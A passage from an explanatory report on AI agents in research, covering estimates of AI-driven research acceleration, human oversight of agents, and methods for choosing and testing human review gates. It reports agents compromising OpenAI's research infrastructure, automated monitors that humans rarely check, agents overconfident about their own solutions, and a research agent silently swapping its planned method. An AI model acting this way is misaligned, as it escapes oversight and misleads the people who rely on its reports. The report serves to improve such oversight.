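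The rise since February is more convincing than the exact level. The February figure was below 1%. With the same rating method, a rater that wrongly promoted a tenth of all AL3 tasks would have produced a higher figure unless very little work was at AL3 then. But borderline tasks may have become more common since, which would give the rater more chances to make mistakes.

Even a perfectly accurate rating wouldn't measure how well people supervised. A researcher supervising an AL4 task could read every log or approve the result without reading it. If a researcher stopped directing a task closely because she was short of time, its rating might move from AL3 to AL4. A higher index can therefore reflect better agents, less careful supervision, or both.

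### A test of choosing the next step

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, people are still better than AI at picking important problems, deciding whether to believe a result, and recognising when to give up on an approach. Anthropic has also tested these kinds of judgement.

The company picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 64%.

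Researchers had made a poor choice in every one of these cases, because Anthropic selected them for that reason. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share d of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher in

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

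of cases. This exceeds one half only when d is above 68%. Few researchers go wrong that often, so the results don't support letting the model choose every next step. They do suggest that a second opinion could be useful when a project is going badly, provided the researcher can recognise that it is.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is still evidence that judgement is getting better, although a Claude model was the judge throughout. Anthropic calls the result an early signal.

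### Code written, work led and research progress

None of these measures shows how fast research is advancing. For that there is one outside estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between August and October, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The available figures measure quite different things:

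| Quantity | Value | Who measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Over 80% of merged lines, May 2026 | Anthropic, self-reported | Whether the code mattered |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level, spring 2026 | Anthropic, self-reported | Quality and difficulty |
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, August 2026 | OpenAI, self-reported | What the agents achieved |
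| Work led by AI | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, self-reported and rated by its own models | The importance of each task |
| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate, since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data | Work that is hard to score |

The figure for Claude's share of the code is probably accurate as a count. Anthropic says it is conservative, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include automatically generated code. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. But Anthropic also says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

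Amdahl's law explains why AI can write most of a project's code but speed the project up only a little. If writing code took 30% of a project's time and AI now writes 80% of that code instantly, the project still takes 76% of its original time (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. Some of the code may also be for work that nobody would otherwise have done, in which case it saves no time. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of work.

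Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures only how long the agents ran, although it may sound like three extra researchers. Three agents that pursue the same bad idea for a day add three workdays. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company notes that its computing power had grown too.

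Researchers' impressions of their own productivity are an even weaker measure of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

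### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes roughly 80% of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. After allowing for weaknesses in the data, it says progress on well-defined tasks could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

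Research that is twice as fast as before may not be twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without that contribution would be 1.18. AI would then make research about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). At the ends of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.1. This method slightly understates AI's full effect, because AI was already helping during the earlier period.

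Anthropic's statements fit the middle of that range. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors) that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the increase doesn't show that research sped up between the two publications.

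The figure of 1.9 may be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Agents work best when a program can score each attempt, so progress that depends on harder judgements may have sped up less. However, METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

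Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

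The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain, but METR found it in a company where researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. This supports Anthropic's argument in *When AI builds itself* that agents can speed up research without good judgement of their own, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Human judgement may still be as important as before, since each decision affects more work if people make the same number of decisions about more experiments.

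Better measurements could help separate these effects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking, among other things, the share of R&D spending that goes to capital and whether oversight keeps up with automation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends measuring the models themselves by their perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower is better. By OpenAI's own measurements, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Researchers can calculate perplexity without deciding who led the work, but for the same reason it can't show how much of the improvement came from agents.

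### Decisions that people keep

Both companies say that people choose the research direction, but their published accounts are more specific about what people decide than about who decides it. Procedures for dangerous capabilities are clearer about who decides. In 2025 safety plans, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a committee of its board, Google DeepMind sent response plans to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, and Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release, but the researchers themselves usually judge whether an ordinary experiment supports its conclusion. At Sakana AI, for instance, the team chose which of its system's ideas and papers to send to reviewers, and at Meta a person wrote the detailed specification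 that made the agent's benchmarks harder.

Restricting computing power can slow research less than expected. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with new restrictions. In August it added further restrictions for Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. The August restrictions limited work on the riskiest model, as intended, but hardly reduced the total amount of training. Anyone who wants to slow research as a whole also has to decide how the freed computing power is used.

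People see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to Mint, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of them. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one or two million.

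That may be a sensible use of their time if the monitors pick the right 50. But the monitors look for dangerous behaviour, and an agent that compares its method with a weak baseline is not behaving dangerously. The figures are therefore evidence about security, and give little indication of whether anyone checks the research.

Before a large training run, people also have to decide whether it is safe to start. They can use a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did. Making one for training is harder because the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The argument has to rely on how earlier models behaved, how well the training environment would contain a model that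 misbehaved, and which results would make the company stop. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, not only before it starts.

Agents can gather the evidence for a safety case, and a rule check can confirm that every claim in it has a source. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes judgement, and whoever decides needs the authority to stop the run. Estimates of research speed also matter, because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the company appears to have crossed it already. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its standing under the policy. The company's judgement about the threshold will rest largely on the evidence that it removed from METR's report.

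## How can a team choose its human decision points and test them?

A research team that uses agents has to decide where its pipeline should stop for a person. It needs enough of these decision points to keep errors out of the paper, but not so many that reviewers run out of attention. The team can first choose them by examining each stage in turn, then measure how well they work.

### Four criteria for a stage

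- Can a rule check the output? Fixed code can confirm that every number in a paper matches the log, but not that the experiment tests the question.
- How much would an undetected error cost? A crashed run wastes some computing, while a weak baseline can make a useless method look good to everyone who reads the paper.
- Can a later stage undo the error? Just before publication, a person can still tone down an overstated conclusion but can't supply a comparison that nobody ran.
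- How unfamiliar is the task to the model? Agents are probably more likely to go wrong on methods and data that were rare in their training.

These criteria fit into a rough test. A gate is worth having if

b × s × C > t

Here b is the probability that the stage's output contains an error that the rule checks miss, and s is the probability that the reviewer catches it. C is the loss avoided by catching the error at this point, and t is the time and other resources the review takes, including time lost to false alarms. Good rule checks lower b, and an unfamiliar task raises it. C is large when an error does a lot of damage and later stages can't undo it.

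Take the study of method A against method B. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has picked a weak version of B, the reviewer would notice half the time, and an unnoticed mistake would waste 40 hours of work. The gate then saves four hours on average, so an hour's review is worthwhile. The criteria apply to the rest of the study as follows:

| Part of the study | Can a rule check it? | Cost of an undetected error | Can a later stage undo it? | Familiar to the model? | Arrangement |
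|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, baseline, data and metric | Only in part, such as equal tuning budgets | A wrong verdict on A | Only by repeating the experiments | Less so, because A is new | Human gate before training |
| Standard training code | Mostly | Usually a wasted run | Yes | Yes | Automatic tests |
| Code for method A itself | Only that it runs | The study tests something other than A | Only by repeating the experiments | No | A person reads this part |
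| Training runs | Mostly | Wasted computing | Yes | Yes | Rule checks that can stop a run |
| Interpretation and decision to publish | No | Other people build on a false claim | Rarely | Partly | Human gate before publication |

The researcher approves the question, baseline, data and metric together, so she is interrupted once instead of four times. Because there are no results yet, she can't favour a design for making A look good.

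### How much attention should a gate get?

Zhu and colleagues, who tested a pipeline with and without human gates, also derived a formula for dividing a researcher's attention. In their model, an agent produces n candidate outputs at a stage and keeps the best. Candidate quality follows a Fréchet distribution, which has a long upper tail. Its shape parameter, χ, describes how alike the candidates are, and when χ is low, a few are much better than the rest.

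The researcher has one unit of attention. She spends a share λ at the stage's gate and the remaining 1 − λ on general oversight of the workflow. The productivity of her attention is ψA at the gate and ψZ in general oversight. The quality of the final output is

Q = Q̃ × exp(ψZ(1 − λ)) × exp(−χ n e^(−ψA λ))

where Q̃ is the quality before any oversight. The middle factor is the benefit of general oversight. The last factor is a loss that Zhu and colleagues call a coordination burden. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the gate gets more attention. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

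−ψZ + χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ) = 0

The first term is the benefit she gives up by moving a little attention away from general oversight, and the second is the benefit she gains at the gate. They balance at

λ* = (1/ψA) ln(χ n ψA / ψZ)

With χ = 1, ψA = 2 and ψZ = 1, the gate should get 0.35 of her attention for one candidate, 0.69 for two and 0.90 for three. For four candidates the formula gives 1.04, so the gate should get all of her attention.

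Under the formula, a team should have no gate when χ n ψA is no larger than ψZ, because even the first minute of attention would do at least as much good in general oversight. This can happen when there are few candidates, the gate is not very productive, or general oversight works well. If ψZ were 2 instead of 1 in the example, the share for one candidate would fall from 0.35 to zero.

Doubling one number can therefore remove a gate. Zhu and colleagues did not measure any of these numbers, and their experiment did not vary the amount of attention. Setting χ = 1 is also just a convenient choice, since the average quality in the model is finite only when χ is above 1. With χ = 1.5, the share for one candidate would be 0.55.

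The model also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. In it, more attention at the gate always reduces the loss, and the reviewer never approves a bad output or rejects the best one. A low ψA could represent a reviewer who improves the output only a little, but not one who makes it worse.

The formula has two further limits as a guide to choosing gates. The model's measure of how familiar a task is affects Q̃ but cancels out of λ*, so the formula gives the same share of attention for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It also treats each stage separately, so it doesn't show how to divide the researcher's time among stages. With three stages of one candidate each, the gates would together need slightly more than her whole attention. It is still plausible, as the formula implies, that a choice among many candidates deserves more scrutiny than a choice among few.

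### Fixed gates and triggered pauses

A fixed gate stops every run at the same stage, including runs in which nothing has gone wrong. AutoResearchClaw also has an alternative, SmartPause, which estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher, so the system pauses more frequently at stages where she often overrules it and goes ahead without her at stages where she nearly always approves.

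Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately from the fixed gates, and its use of past approvals is risky. Suppose a reviewer never rejects a sound output. At one stage, 10% of the outputs are wrong and she catches them all. At another, 20% are wrong and she catches half. She approves 90% at both stages, so her approvals would affect SmartPause in the same way, even though one in nine of the outputs she approved at the second stage is wrong. A tired reviewer who approves everything would train the system to stop pausing for her review.

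Uncertainty is also a poor trigger for human review when a system is confidently wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the chance that a programming solution written by the same model was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex agents that reviewed finished solutions estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of the solutions passed. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI estimates that 30% of them are broken. Even if every solution to a broken task was correct but marked as a failure, at most 65% of the solutions would have been correct.

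Across the models and methods in the study, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher. A pipeline that paused only for estimates below 0.7 would have missed all of these failures. Raising the threshold would catch more failures, but it would also stop many more successes, because the two groups received similar estimates. When agents reviewed finished solutions in the ordinary way, a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

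Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the share of failures with estimates of 0.7 or more from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so a pipeline would have paused more often but not at better moments. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered theirs more for bad solutions, although these differences could be due to chance.

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, but the problem appears in more than one test. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five of its benchmarks. Watching each step more closely may not solve the problem. According to *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), confidence in individual steps is not enough to identify failures in long tasks, because these failures often depend on how the steps relate to one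 another.

An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. Agents could ask a simulated person about these details. On the software tasks, four leading models from early 2026 asked about only 24% to 36% of them. The models solved 67% to 85% of these tasks when given full information, but at most about 10% when they had to decide what to ask. Training can help, as a smaller model asked better questions and solved more tasks after practice with a suitable reward.

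*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research system in which an agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or ask for feedback. It may ask, for example, because the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions. This helps when the agent recognises a difficult choice, but an agent that sees only one sensible direction will carry on even if that direction is wrong.

### Pausing when something changes

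A pipeline can instead pause whenever fixed code detects a chosen event, however confident the agent is. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for geographic data with nine human checkpoints. Six are routine steps in a study: the opening interview about the topic, the choice of idea, each round of automated review, the report of findings, certain figures and the final submission. The other three depend on circumstances: the agent must get permission for restricted or very large downloads, ask before replacing missing data with synthetic data, and request help when the pipeline is blocked.

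Zhou and colleagues explain that events such as failed code or an unavailable dataset need a person because an agent may respond by finding other data, changing the analysis or even reframing the research question. Each of these responses can keep the pipeline running but change what the study is about.

In a study of crime in Atlanta, NORA couldn't access the source of the crime data. It reported the gap, and the researcher supplied an official file. But when a software library failed, NORA replaced a planned neural network with a tree-based model. None of the nine checkpoints specifically covers a change of method. In machine learning research, such a change could mean using an easier baseline.

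Triggers also miss problems that cause no failure. In another study, NORA used street-level photographs to measure the height of ground floors in a New Jersey town. It took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and did not detect that the list was incomplete. It missed roughly 80 usable panoramas, and the gap affected every later statistic. The download had worked, so nothing triggered a pause. A fixed gate where somebody asked how well the data covered the town would have been more likely to catch the gap.

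The two kinds of pause therefore work best together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule, which is to call a person if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. A research team could add a fourth trigger, any departure from the approved plan. Fixed code can compare the datasets, methods and metric in a run with those the researcher approved, and stop the run if they differ. The team should also decide which pauses no setting can switch off. In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the system never approves its own permission requests or high-risk actions, even at its highest level of autonomy.

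When one person supervises several agents, the best moment to ask also depends on the other agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), an agent that lacks a detail can search for it, ask the person, or get on with other work. Let p be the probability that the detail is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

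q(k) = p α (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p and α are both 0.5, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so asking becomes more attractive. An agent with other work may benefit from asking earlier because it can do that work while it waits. The best order for the person to answer in depends on all the waiting questions, so agents that each consider only their own uncertainty won't find it. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay one another cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that agents know what they are missing and that the person's answers are always correct.

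### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A team can measure s, the share of errors that its reviewers catch. It takes finished studies that it believes are sound, plants a known error in some of them and sends them all through normal review. The reviewers know that tests take place but not which studies contain an error. They should have the same time and evidence as usual, or the test will measure a different kind of review. Someone outside the review keeps a list of the planted errors and removes the errors afterwards.

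In the study of A and B, suitable errors would include copying test images into the training set, giving B a tenth of A's tuning budget, and reporting the best seed's score as typical. The standards Trinh and colleagues set for the gaps in their tasks also suit planted errors. Each gap had to be realistic, be serious enough to prevent a correct solution, be independent of the others, and have one clear answer. A colleague who knows about a planted error should also confirm that the evidence given to the reviewer is enough to detect it.

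Suppose the reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors. The estimate p̂ is 70%, but 20 errors are a small sample. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval for the share of planted errors caught runs from about 48% to 85%. If 20% of claims are wrong before review and reviewers reject 10% of the sound ones, that interval implies that between 4% and 13% of approved claims are wrong. The team can estimate the rejection rate for sound claims from the unaltered studies in the test. Catching 70 of 100 planted errors would narrow the interval to between 60% and 78%.

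Small tests are also poor at comparing review arrangements. If one group of reviewers caught 14 of 20 errors with the logs and another caught 8 of 20 without them, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.11. The team might reasonably keep giving reviewers the logs, but it would not have shown that the logs help.

The team should report results for each type of error as well as the total. Reviewers might catch every mismatched number but hardly any weak baselines, in which case the overall 70% depends on how many errors of each type the team planted. A rule-based check could look for mismatched numbers instead, leaving reviewers more time for weak baselines. The main limitation is that a team can plant only errors it has thought of, and its reviewers may do worse on others.

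The same method works for triggered pauses. The team can hide a dataset or put a contradiction in the plan, and see whether the pipeline stops. It should count unnecessary questions too. Trinh and colleagues combine *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, with *precision*, the share of its questions that are relevant:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores only 14.5%. The agent should carry out the task during the test, rather than only say what it would do, because *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging proposed actions.

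### How many outputs to audit

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes but not how many mistakes the pipeline makes. To estimate that, the team can draw a random sample of approved outputs and check each one thoroughly, if possible by rerunning the code. The sample has to be random because outputs that a monitor has flagged or a researcher finds interesting may not be typical.

An audit that finds no errors in 60 outputs is still compatible with an error rate of about 5%. If a share p of outputs contain an error, the chance of finding none in 60 is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n outputs without an error. The team would need about 300 error-free outputs to bring the limit down to 1%. One error in 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

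The rule assumes that the auditor finds every error. If she catches only 70% of them, the limit after 60 clean outputs rises from 5% to about 7%. A clean audit is also weak evidence about a new kind of project or a new model, so the team should sample again after a major change.

### A model report

A reader can judge a result better if the report includes the attempts, the exclusions, the other designs and the people or agents responsible for each decision. For the study of A and B, it could read like this, with invented numbers:

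> Method A labelled 91.2% of 10,000 test images correctly and method B 90.6%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.0). The interval allows for random seeds and the sampling of test images, but not for the choice of design. The agent scored 24 variants of each method on validation data, with equal tuning time. It retrained the highest scorer of each with ten seeds and used the test set once, at the end. Two other runs of A crashed without a score. The researcher excluded another run of B, before seeing its score, because it had loaded the images in the wrong format. On a second dataset, the gap was 0.1 points (−0.4 to 0.6). On the rarest class in the first dataset, B was 0.8 points better. The team did not try larger networks. The researcher chose the question and the metric before training began, and replaced the agent's baseline with a stronger published version of B. The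 agent wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the report. When the planned second dataset would not download, the pipeline stopped and the researcher approved a substitute. She read the code for A, the code that splits the data and the log of all runs. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment independently.

The report takes a few minutes to read. The results for the second dataset and the rare class show that A's advantage may not hold far beyond the original comparison.

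Zhou and colleagues list the researcher's interventions in each of their studies, much as the report's last paragraph does. Such a list also reveals decisions that no person made. The seven interventions listed for the Atlanta study include supplying the crime data but not approving the tree-based replacement.
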